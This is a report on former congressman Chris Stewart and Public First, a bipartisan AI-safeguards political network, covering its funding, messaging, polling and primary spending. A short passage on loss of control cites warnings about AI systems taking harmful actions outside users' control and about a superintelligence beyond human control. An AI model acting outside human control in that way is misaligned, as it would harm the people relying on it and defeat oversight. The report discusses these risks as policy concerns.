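# Chris Stewart and the Republican Case for AI Safeguards in Public First

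## How Chris Stewart came to Public First and how the network is set up

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The political network, which they launched in November 2025, spends money to elect candidates who favor rules for artificial intelligence. Each founder leads the arm that supports candidates of his own party. The rules they want, which the network calls AI safeguards, include protections for children, published safety plans from AI companies, and pre-release tests of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

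A group with that agenda needs Republicans. The party held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, so no federal AI law could pass without its votes, and its members disagree about whether such laws are a good idea. Stewart acknowledged the split in November 2025. The Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development* reported that some factions were lobbying for deregulation, while others wanted the White House to consider people whose jobs AI might replace. Stewart defended Donald Trump through the 2019 impeachment hearings, so he can argue for regulation without seeming to speak for Democrats. He also thinks the partisan gap among voters is small. "This is an 80/20 issue," he told the Deseret News during Utah's 2026 primary campaign. The network relies on surveys in which about 80% of voters want government guardrails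 on AI even if they slow development.

### From the House to AI policy

Stewart flew for the Air Force for 14 years and ran an energy and environmental consulting firm before representing Utah's 2nd District in the House from January 2013 to September 2023. He served on the Intelligence and Appropriations Committees and on a Republican task force on China.

Stewart traces his interest in AI rules to his time on the Intelligence Committee. Looking back in 2026, he told the Deseret News that the committee helped approve Project Maven, a Pentagon program that brought AI into military intelligence, and that the experience showed him both the technology's risks and its importance in the competition with China. He did not say exactly what about Maven alarmed him. He summarized what he wants as "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released." Of these, testing follows most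 easily from work on a military system.

The concern for children has a clearer origin in his record. In January 2023, almost three years before Public First existed, Stewart was a conservative Republican in Congress promoting a federal bill to make it illegal for social media platforms to give access to anyone under 16. The bill did not become law.

Stewart resigned in September 2023 for family reasons and went into lobbying. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Chris Stewart isn’t leaving Washington yet, starts new lobbying firm* (2023) reported that his firm, Skyline Capitol, advertised expertise in defense, technology, automotive and transportation. Federal rules barred him from lobbying his former colleagues for a year. "I never wanted to be a lobbyist," he said in KSL NewsRadio's *Former Rep. Chris Stewart announces new job at new lobbying firm* (2023), but he said he had come to see the work as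 an extension of what he did in Congress.

Most of Skyline Capitol's business has had little to do with AI safeguards. The firm made nearly $5 million in just under three years, mainly from clients with an interest in military spending, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *How a former Utah congressman is profiting from Trump’s Iran war* (2026). Its income rose from $1.16 million in 2024 to $2.65 million in 2025. Its clients include the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, as well as Taiwan, Turkey, Azerbaijan and Rwanda.

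The firm has at least one client in AI policy. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying disclosures, records that the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, hired Skyline Capitol and reported $130,000 across four filings, with Stewart among the lobbyists. A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) that the firm's Clay White signed on July 8 also lists Stewart as a lobbyist on AI. The bills in it include the GUARD Act, on chatbots and minors; the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act; and several measures on advanced chips, among them the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act. Public First also campaigns on children, jobs and chips. So in 2026 Stewart was lobbying Congress about AI for a client while he led a political committee that helps elect members of Congress partly because of their positions on AI. The law allows a person to do both.

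Stewart's most prominent AI post before Public First was at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank where many Trump officials worked between the two Trump administrations. Half a dozen cabinet secretaries have ties to it, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins co-founded it. On October 15, 2025, the institute announced an AI and emerging technology team with Stewart as its chair (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). The other members included policy director Yusuf Mahmood, a former law clerk for Senator Todd Young, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House. Stewart said the team took inspiration from the administration's AI Action Plan, and in one statement he spoke of both protecting "American families and workers" and staying at the forefront of AI development.

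Stewart is no longer AI chair at the America First Policy Institute. By September 15, 2026, the institute was giving that title to Michael Faulkender, who also co-chairs its work on the economy and trade. It is unclear when or why the change happened. A Deseret News biography, *Chris Stewart*, lists Stewart's current titles as chairman of Public First and president of Skyline Capitol.

### The launch in November 2025

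Stewart's think-tank project and his election network were announced a day apart. On Monday, November 24, 2025, the America First Policy Institute (2025) published its America First AI Agenda and announced a three-year, $10 million initiative to develop conservative AI policy. Stewart and Carson announced Public First the next day, Tuesday, November 25. The weekday comes from a Daily Caller report excerpted by the Institute for Family Studies. The date is consistent with the federal registration of Stewart's Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, which Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money, also dates to November 25.

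The founders set a target of $50 million. They planned separate Republican and Democratic super PACs, plus a nonprofit to advocate for AI policy, according to the press release and The Hill report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. "This isn't a partisan issue," Stewart said in the release, arguing that government had already failed to act on other emerging technologies. Carson spoke more broadly of risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity," as quoted in danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*.

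The press release also attacked "anti-safeguard super PACs." The main target was Leading the Future, a rival network that started in August 2025. It favors rapid AI development, light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders support Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that other supporters at the start included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway. The network's two leaders are Zac Moffatt, who comes from Republican politics, and Josh Vlasto, who comes from Democratic politics. Like Public First, it has a super PAC for each party: American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats.

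Leading the Future was following a method that had already worked for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 that industry's super PAC, Fairshake, put about $200 million into elections and supported friendly candidates of both parties. Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) recounted. Public First exists largely to stop AI companies from repeating that success unopposed. Its founders think lawmakers who favor safeguards will hold their position if they know someone will spend money to defend them.

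The networks' sharpest policy dispute is over preemption, where a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. States have passed most of the AI laws in the United States, so a federal law that preempted them and put little in their place would remove most of the existing rules. Public First has fought attempts to pass such a law. But the two sides are closer than their advertising suggests. Both support some protections for children online, and Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach.

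### How money moves through the network

Public First now consists of one nonprofit and three super PACs. The nonprofit, Public First Action, is organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It may take part in politics as long as politics is not its primary purpose, and it does not have to disclose its donors. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Public First PAC, which was not part of the original announcement, can support either.

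The simplest way for a donor to help a Republican candidate who favors AI safeguards is to write a check to Defending Our Values PAC, which must then report the donor's name and the amount. When the PAC buys an advertisement for the candidate, it reports the purchase as an independent expenditure, listing the amount, the candidate and whether the spending supported or opposed them. Anyone can use these reports to see who gave to the PAC and which races it spent money on.

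The donor can also give to Public First Action, a nonprofit that passes money to Defending Our Values PAC. The PAC reports the nonprofit as the source, so a voter who looks up the advertisement can trace the money only as far as Public First Action. A third option is to give to Public First PAC, which discloses its donors and then transfers money to the two party committees. The donors' names stay public, but it becomes harder to tell whose money paid for which advertisement. Public First Action can also pay for advertising itself, without going through a super PAC.

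Much of the network's money passes through its nonprofit. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists dated transfers that begin with $50,000 on December 24, 2025 and include $3 million on April 16, 2026. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* put the total at no less than $5.5 million through the first quarter of 2026, and criticized the group for hiding its own donors while demanding transparency from AI companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC alone received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter.

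None of that $5.5 million came from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, if the network has kept to the terms of the company's gift. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given Public First Action $20 million, on the condition that the money not influence federal elections. A spokesman for the network told CNBC that the gift was for educating the public on AI policy. Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million came from other donors, whom the public cannot identify. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because a large gift for public education lets the nonprofit spend more of its other money on elections. Opponents have emphasized the connection to Anthropic despite the restriction.

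That restriction doesn't apply to Anthropic's employees when they give their own money. Citation Needed counts about $3.15 million in personal gifts from them to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on May 4, 2026. The largest disclosed individual donor in the first quarter, the Berkeley AI researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that he was particularly motivated by Leading the Future's spending.

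Leading the Future is more open about its election money than Public First because its super PAC takes funds from named donors. It also finances a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which can keep its donors private, but Transformer found that this group was not the main channel for election spending. At that point, Public First was the only AI network sending money from a 501(c)(4) into super PACs.

### How much the network has raised

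Public First passed its original target within five months. In April 2026 Carson said Public First Action had more than $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. In June the group announced it had raised more than $80 million in all, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against industry spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, and a source told Axios that Anthropic had not given again since February. CNBC still reported the $80 million figure in July.

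If that total is right, Anthropic supplied at most a quarter of it. Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company, which is reasonable for the money from named donors but not for the total. Roughly $55 million came from donors the public cannot identify, after subtracting Anthropic's gift and a few million dollars from named individuals. Carson told CNBC that these donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

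Outsiders can't check the $80 million against public filings, since most of it went to the nonprofit. Reported totals for Leading the Future vary. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and more than $140 million with its affiliates by April 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) put its fundraising from August through December at just over $50 million, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported a figure of more than $75 million in June. The higher numbers may include pledges and money that went to affiliates. By the groups' own totals, Leading the Future had the larger budget, but not overwhelmingly so.

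Stewart's part of the network has had less money than the Democratic part. In the first quarter of 2026, Public First PAC sent $740,000 to the Democratic committee and $300,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. In the second quarter it sent $3.3 million to the Democratic committee, which was then spending heavily on a House primary in New York. Defending Our Values PAC had just under $315,000 in the bank at the end of June, down from about $1.3 million at the end of March. A low balance doesn't mean much by itself, because a nonprofit with tens of millions of dollars can refill the account. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republican candidates, including money for polling conservatives on AI.

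## The arguments made to conservatives: children, jobs, China and Big Tech

In June 2026, Stewart told the Deseret News that his three aims were privacy, protecting children and testing models before release. In a press release that month, which Axios quoted, he again mentioned children, but listed American workers and keeping advanced technology away from China instead of privacy and testing. The second list is closer to the network's usual pitch to conservatives, which also includes a good deal of hostility to Big Tech but little about privacy.

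The pitch doesn't match the network's policy list very well. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, it named four priorities: transparency from frontier developers, a federal framework that preempts state laws only if it is stronger, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) gave much the same list. Neither children nor jobs is a separate priority, although Anthropic mentioned both elsewhere in the announcement.

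### Children

The argument about children, which appeals to parental authority, is that AI companies put chatbots in front of minors without enough protection and without telling parents what the products do. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda*, published while Stewart chaired the institute's AI team, accused AI companies of cutting parents out. It proposed laws that would require age verification for chatbots and app stores, ban chatbot conversations with minors about suicide, self-harm or sex, and require companies to detect dangerous conversations and report them to parents and the government. The reporting requirement is in tension with Stewart's concern for privacy, since a company would have to monitor children's chats to comply.

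In an op-ed for the Deseret News, Stewart urged Utah legislators to pass a different kind of law, HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required developers of certain frontier models to publish and carry out plans for public safety and child protection, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The Deseret News (2026) reported fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Stewart compared the bill's requirements to safety features in cars and trials for new medicines.

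Another op-ed in the Deseret News presented HB 286 as the next step after Utah's laws on social media, smartphones and app stores, which state Republicans passed despite heavy lobbying from technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* that states should stay free to act until Congress passes national protections such as her Kids Online Safety Act. These conservatives believe that waiting for social media companies to protect children voluntarily didn't work.

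But this precedent supports only part of HB 286. Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, expected his chamber to back a separate Fiefia bill on chatbots and minors because it resembled the state's 2023 social media laws. He worried that HB 286 would influence how companies build models, and he wanted a "super light touch" there. The two positions are consistent. Child safety was helping to win support for a broader bill about severe risks from frontier models, and someone who accepts the comparison with social media needs another reason to support the rest of the bill.

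Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, objected to both bills. He told the Deseret News that they blamed AI for deeper mental health problems, relied on a few unrepresentative cases, and could violate the First Amendment by controlling what users can read. The speech objection to the chatbot bill is serious because courts have put Utah's social media protections on hold, but it is much weaker against HB 286, which left companies to write their own plans. Frazier is right that a few terrible cases don't establish how common the harm is, but the incident reports HB 286 would have required are one way to find out.

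Other conservatives think keeping children safe with AI is mainly a job for parents. In a poll with Y2 Analytics, the Sutherland Institute (2026), another Utah think tank, found that the state's voters hold parents, technology companies and schools more responsible than government for children's safety with AI, but also broadly support regulation. Disclosure rules fit both views fairly well, since parents need information about a product to supervise their children's use of it.

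### Jobs

The jobs argument has the least policy behind it. In November 2025 Stewart said that Republicans would ignore AI's economic effects "at our peril," but the Daily Herald reported that he had few specific ideas for easing the transition for workers. The argument appeals to the populist belief that government should side with American workers against forces that undercut them. In its agenda, the America First Policy Institute compared AI to illegal immigrant labor. It then proposed better data on which skills employers want, more vocational training and apprenticeships, and voluntary guidance on making AI agents reliable.

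None of these measures would stop an employer from replacing a worker with AI. The America First Policy Institute promised to protect workers from "incompetent, unreliable AI," which leaves out the more important case, where the AI does the job well. Guidance that makes agents more reliable could speed up replacement. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, one of the bills Stewart's firm lobbied on, is more specific, but as its title suggests, it is about information. In August 2026, the institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* still said that AI should "augment the workers" who make abundance possible.

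Republicans who favor faster development reply that AI will create jobs, particularly in manufacturing and data center construction, an argument the institute's agenda also includes. When Stewart began making his case, the evidence was mixed. The Yale Budget Lab had found no "discernible disruption" to the labor market in October 2025, while unemployment among recent college graduates had risen from 4.4% to 5.3% in a year. AI has advanced quickly for another year since then, so these figures are weak evidence about the present. Stewart could answer that training programs take years to build, so waiting for mass layoffs would be too late. That is a good reason to start early, but retraining won't help much if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for.

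### China

Almost everyone in this debate wants the United States to stay ahead of China. They disagree about what would cause it to fall behind.

Opponents of state AI laws argue that America's lead over China depends on speed, and that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers and benefit China. In *To beat China on AI, we must block mishmash of state rules*, George P. Bush (2025) said he believes in states' rights but made an exception for AI because the technology moves too fast and crosses state lines. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, told a House committee that a moratorium on state laws would help American companies compete with China. He added that existing laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products cover many of AI's harms.

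Public First's case starts with computing power. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. If American companies sell those chips to China, they give away an advantage that deregulation at home can't restore. Anthropic (2026) calls for tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, plus measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. The institute's narrower agenda included a ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China but no limit on finished chips.

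Conservatives outside the network also support export controls. According to The Daily Signal's *Heritage Action Joins Letter Urging AI Protections Against China*, Heritage Action and its allies endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers chips, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. An op-ed in The Washington Times (2026) accused Big Tech's allies of warning that regulation would let China win while asking for permission to sell China the chips it needs. The usual objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which is one reason supporters also want to restrict the equipment.

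Anyone who holds both positions can fairly be called a hypocrite, but that doesn't refute the claim about state laws. A senator who wants to beat China could consistently vote both to restrict chip sales and to preempt every state AI law. So although export controls are the strongest part of the network's China argument, they do little to support the case for safeguards at home.

In his Utah op-ed, Stewart argued that other countries adopt American technology partly because it comes from a system with transparency and the rule of law, and that disclosure rules strengthen this advantage. This is plausible for allied governments but less convincing for ordinary commercial buyers. CSET's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026) summarized reporting that businesses were weighing the lower cost and greater flexibility of Chinese models, along with uncertainty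 about how Washington would govern AI. Both sides can cite that uncertainty, since almost any clear federal rule would reduce it.

The opponents' argument is also weak on how much state laws slow AI companies down. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argued that fears of a patchwork are exaggerated because leading state laws increasingly act as a national standard. California's SB 53 applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and mainly requires them to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Companies of that size can afford this. The objection would be much stronger against laws that conflict with each other or dictate how to design a model, and state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills. An estimate of the delay in months or dollars would help settle the question, but the public debate has mostly lacked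 one.

Testing before release takes time too. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued that American dominance in AI requires breakthroughs in testing and securing frontier models, so testing and leadership need not conflict. Frazier also opposed Utah's bills, which suggests that support for testing extends beyond supporters of state regulation.

Five months before Public First launched, Stewart urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and accept more risk than it usually tolerates in a Roll Call op-ed, *AI can sharpen America's edge in the Pacific* (2025). He didn't call for safeguards. Fast military adoption is compatible with careful public release, but Stewart now traces his concern about AI to Project Maven, which he dealt with in Congress years before the op-ed, and he didn't mention that concern in it.

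### Big Tech and big government

When Public First Action announced its Republican project in July 2026, Stewart said AI executives had spent millions telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation," according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). "Republicans know better," he added. Many conservatives believe that large technology companies are hostile to them. In its agenda, the America First Policy Institute accused Silicon Valley of spreading "woke propaganda" and cited AI models that had defamed conservatives. It proposed that companies publish the value judgments they build into their models, along with test results and significant security incidents. Conservatives worried about bias and researchers worried about dangerous capabilities can both support this disclosure.

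Stewart's line is an exaggeration. Leading the Future supports some protections for children, and it backed New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after lawmakers weakened it. The dispute is over which guardrails to adopt and who should set them.

Some conservatives fear the federal government more than Big Tech. A writer for The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative outlet, argued that giving federal officials power to approve AI models would concentrate power further. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that Republicans were split on whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat, and that very conservative voters chose government by 11 points.

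Stewart has a reply when the subject is state law. In his Utah op-ed, he quoted Ronald Reagan's joke about the words "I'm from the government and I'm here to help," and argued that local legislators make better policy because they live among the people affected. That argument doesn't support his third aim, testing models before release, because he wants guidance on AI from the federal government. The institute's agenda gave Washington a limited role. It called for funding the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would promote American leadership in AI, measure AI capabilities relevant to national security and issue voluntary guidance on AI security. It didn't propose requiring companies to submit their models to the center before release. By May 2026, more than 60 of President Trump's allies had gone much further, asking him for mandatory testing and government approval of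 potentially dangerous frontier models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Whether the rules would help Anthropic

Criticizing Big Tech is awkward for a network whose largest known donor, Anthropic, is an AI company valued at close to $1 trillion. Anthropic gave Public First Action a second $20 million in July 2026, bringing its total to $40 million. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had already accused the company of using blue states to impose "Woke AI and other AI regulations," as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Citation Needed notes that critics think Anthropic's policies would benefit its business. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI and their wealthiest allies as donors with a financial interest in how government regulates AI.

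The rules could help Anthropic in several ways. Compliance usually costs small firms a larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones. A mandate would also be cheap for a developer that already tests its models and publishes safety plans, and more expensive for a rival that doesn't. Export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Anthropic replies that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency laws should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. Public First notes that it is banned from using Anthropic's gifts in elections and that it also has donors at rival AI companies.

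An exemption for small developers largely answers the first concern. It doesn't answer the others, and Anthropic clearly stands to gain from controls that limit Chinese rivals. But self-interest alone is a poor explanation for everything the company wants. In July it called for the government to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and it builds some of the models most likely to fall under such a rule. Heritage Action also supports export controls, which is some evidence that there is a case for them apart from Anthropic's profits. The network could make this defense more credibly if it disclosed the rest of its donors, as Transformer has urged.

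### Polling

The Deseret News did not name the surveys behind Stewart's 80/20 claim, but other polls have found similar levels of general support. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans supported safety guardrails.

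Stewart's op-ed cited 90% support in Utah for legislation like HB 286 without saying who paid for the poll. Public Opinion Strategies conducted it in January 2026 for Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups that were promoting the bill. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reported that 90% of voters supported requiring developers to adopt safety and security protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children," including 76% of voters who strongly supported it. Few people will oppose protecting children when the question mentions no drawbacks. Neither that release nor the Deseret News story broke the result down by party.

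Other groups, all of which favor regulation, have published figures for Republicans. Morning Consult interviewed only Republicans for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that Carson co-founded. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked about state power in its *Utah Poll* (2026). It also asked about testing in a national poll, which Cochrane (2026) reported in *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed voters during the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state laws and reported the results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

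| Poll | Sample | Question | Republican result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters, margin of error 4 points | Should oversight mean legally required independent testing, voluntary testing, or neither? | 71% required, 17% voluntary, 12% neither |
| ARI, May 2026 | Same | Should "Big Tech companies" developing powerful AI be barred from policing themselves? | 82% agree |
| Cochrane, May 2026 | National poll | Support for mandatory AI safety testing | 90% of Trump voters |
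| Institute for Family Studies, December 2025 | More than 500 Utah voters, within a national sample of 6,200 | Support for states' right to regulate AI | 63% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,022 voters | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 50% oppose, 31% support |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Same | Should Congress leave state AI laws alone because a ban could weaken protections for children? | 68% yes |

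Stewart's 80/20 claim is about right for Republicans on whether powerful AI needs some outside check, but wrong on who should do the checking. The Republican majority on state power is much smaller, and preemption is the main policy fight between the two networks. The two Common Sense Media results also show how much mentioning children raises support.

ARI's first question is the most useful because it let respondents reject mandatory rules. Some of its other questions were much more leading. One asked respondents whether the government should review AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, or be required to approve them before release, with "neither" as the only alternative. Another attached President Trump's name to a plan for federal testing, so its 77% support partly reflects loyalty to Trump.

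Politico's *Poll* (2026) found the same skepticism among Trump voters about leaving the industry without government safeguards, although they were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters. (Politico's polling firm is also called Public First but has no connection to Stewart's network.) Stewart's network said in July it would pay for its own polling of conservatives, but it doesn't appear to have published any results.

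Polls like these suggest that a Republican candidate who supports safeguards is unlikely to anger most of the party's voters. The issue may still not win many votes, because a person can support testing but choose a candidate based on immigration or prices. In July 2026 Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### Loss of control and extinction

In Stewart's public case, the danger comes from people who misuse AI or companies that are careless with it. Many people who want to regulate AI worry mainly that humans could lose control of very capable systems, perhaps with fatal results for everyone. Stewart doesn't make this argument in any of his three op-eds on AI from 2025 and 2026, or in his statements to the Deseret News and Axios. His Utah article referred to "serious risks" and "significant harm." His most recent op-ed, the Washington Examiner's *America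 must put AI to work defending our critical infrastructure* (2026), dealt with hostile countries using AI for cyberattacks. When he explained why he wanted to test models, he spoke only of learning "what potential threats they have."

Stewart's allies speak more openly about extreme risks from AI. Carson referred to risks to humanity when the network launched. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it warned of AI systems that take harmful actions outside their users' control. The op-ed defending HB 286 as a conservative family measure quoted David Sacks, an unexpected source, on the "nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control.

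Stewart's public statements don't make clear whether he doubts such scenarios or thinks they would put off Republican voters. If he is worried about voters, he may be too cautious. In ARI's poll, 89% of Republicans agreed with Trump that advanced AI needs some safeguards to stop "uncontrolled AI agents" from undermining the economy. Trump's name surely raised that number, but he had already expressed this view on Fox News.

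## Advertisements, spending and results in Republican races

Defending Our Values PAC reported $7.88 million in independent expenditures in the 2026 elections, most of it in Republican primaries. In a district that one party is almost sure to win, its primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Fewer people vote in primaries than in November, so a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can have more effect.

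Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), a page that compiles the PAC's federal filings, gives these totals as of December 1:

| Candidate | Supported or opposed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Supported | $1.49 million |
| Celeste Maloy | Supported | $998,739 |
| Rhett Marques | Supported | $959,908 |
| Alexandra Mealer | Supported | $904,612 |
| Scott Singer | Supported | $857,426 |
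| Kevin Hern | Supported | $808,341 |
| John Cowan | Supported | $758,576 |
| Daniel Franzese | Opposed | $740,265 |
| Pete Ricketts | Supported | $262,625 |
| Briscoe Cain | Opposed | $98,042 |

Singer and Franzese ran in the same Florida House district, so that race was the PAC's largest commitment, at about $1.6 million.

### Choosing candidates and buying advertisements

In February 2026, Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, the questionnaire covered transparency, children, effects on the workforce, national security, whistleblower protections and the balance between federal and state rules. The group said it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic. Defending Our Values PAC also interviews candidates before it endorses them.

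A candidate can win the network's support without much of a public record on AI. In March, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* found little from Mealer on AI beyond a mention of "American Dominance in Critical Technology" on her campaign website. A Public First representative said she had expressed "strong views" on AI privately, but voters can't hold her to views they haven't heard.

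The PAC pays outside firms to produce and place advertising, then reports each purchase. A form that Defending Our Values PAC (2026) filed on February 24, a week before the Texas primary, lists $53,087.87 paid to Connector Inc., a Washington company, for mailers about De La Cruz. A Defending Our Values PAC (2026) filing from July lists $148,575 for a television purchase through Total Video Placements. Groups must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours during the last 20 days before an election. Earlier in a race, they have 48 hours to report spending of $10,000 or more. The forms don't include the text of the advertisements.

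### Texas, Nebraska and Tennessee

De La Cruz, the brother of Representative Monica De La Cruz, ran for a House seat in the San Antonio area. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the PAC spent almost $480,000 on him before the March primary, in which no candidate won a majority. The PAC then spent roughly $1 million more. On his website, he called for stronger export controls on semiconductors and better security at AI labs, which both match the network's agenda. He also called for supporting AI and crypto development.

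Mealer, who ran in eastern Harris County, also had to go to a runoff. Public First's Republican arm spent about $900,000 on her, though her position on AI is harder to reconcile with the network's. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform national regulations with safeguards, and that she hoped to write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens," and Public First has fought such preemption harder than almost anything else.

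Both Texans won their runoffs. By early July, according to CNBC, every candidate the Public First network had supported had won except Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York. Transformer had noted in March that Public First was choosing close contests while Leading the Future backed candidates nearly certain to win, so Public First's early record is more impressive than the same record would be for Leading the Future.

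The PAC spent much less, $262,625, on the primary of Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who supports limits on foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. He won the primary, and in November he won an unexpectedly hard race against Dan Osborn, an independent. The PAC deserves little credit for the November win, because the cryptocurrency network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times as much.

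In Tennessee, the nonprofit Public First Action paid for the advertising itself. Its first advertisement there promoted two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second bill would write into law the national AI framework that Trump called for in an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Blackburn was running for governor at the time, but the advertisement was about her work in the Senate. It is one of the few cases where the network raised child safety and AI policy directly with Republican voters.

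### Maloy's primary in Utah

The PAC's spending on Representative Celeste Maloy became a campaign issue because she had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress. She succeeded him after he resigned. When Utah's district boundaries changed, she ran in the new 3rd District against Phil Lyman, a former state legislator who had challenged Governor Spencer Cox from the right in 2024. The PAC spent nearly $880,000 on advertisements for Maloy in one week in June, the Deseret News reported, and its total eventually reached almost $1 million.

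Stewart said the PAC had interviewed Maloy about AI legislation as it would any other candidate. *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times report on AI money (Wieder, 2026), quotes the group describing her as "someone who's worked the issue." Earlier in the year, she had been a go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House after the administration blocked the state's attempt to require risk disclosures for new AI models.

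Lyman portrayed the endorsement as proof that Maloy was helping Anthropic shape its own regulation. He said she should have mentioned the PAC when she spoke in favor of AI data centers at a debate. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he told the Deseret News. He told Wieder that the PAC's activity felt "very coordinated" and wondered whether Stewart was "still really controlling that seat."

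Lyman didn't point to a specific instance of illegal coordination in either report, and Maloy answered that her campaign cannot coordinate with outside groups. The complaint about data centers was also weak, since the PAC is neutral on them. But Lyman's question about Stewart's influence was fair, because Stewart's PAC spent about $1 million to keep Maloy, his former employee, in office while he was lobbying Congress. The PAC might have picked Maloy without that connection, but outsiders have no good way to separate its policy reasons from the personal ones.

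The candidates had fairly similar views on AI. Both were concerned about how developers were handling a proposed data center in Box Elder County and wanted more transparency about such projects. Lyman said he thought "the future is bright with AI." Maloy won the primary, but Utah Republicans weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI safeguards, so her victory doesn't show which they would prefer.

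### What the advertisements said

One advertisement supporting Celeste Maloy used the line "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down.'" Wieder found that both AI networks had largely avoided mentioning AI in their advertising. The Texas Tribune found the same in Texas, where Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted House candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior." The closest its script came to AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China."

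In its advertising for Bores in Manhattan, by contrast, Public First told Democratic voters that Bores, a computer engineer, "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote New York's RAISE Act to hold large technology companies accountable. The network was evidently willing to talk about AI when it thought the subject would help.

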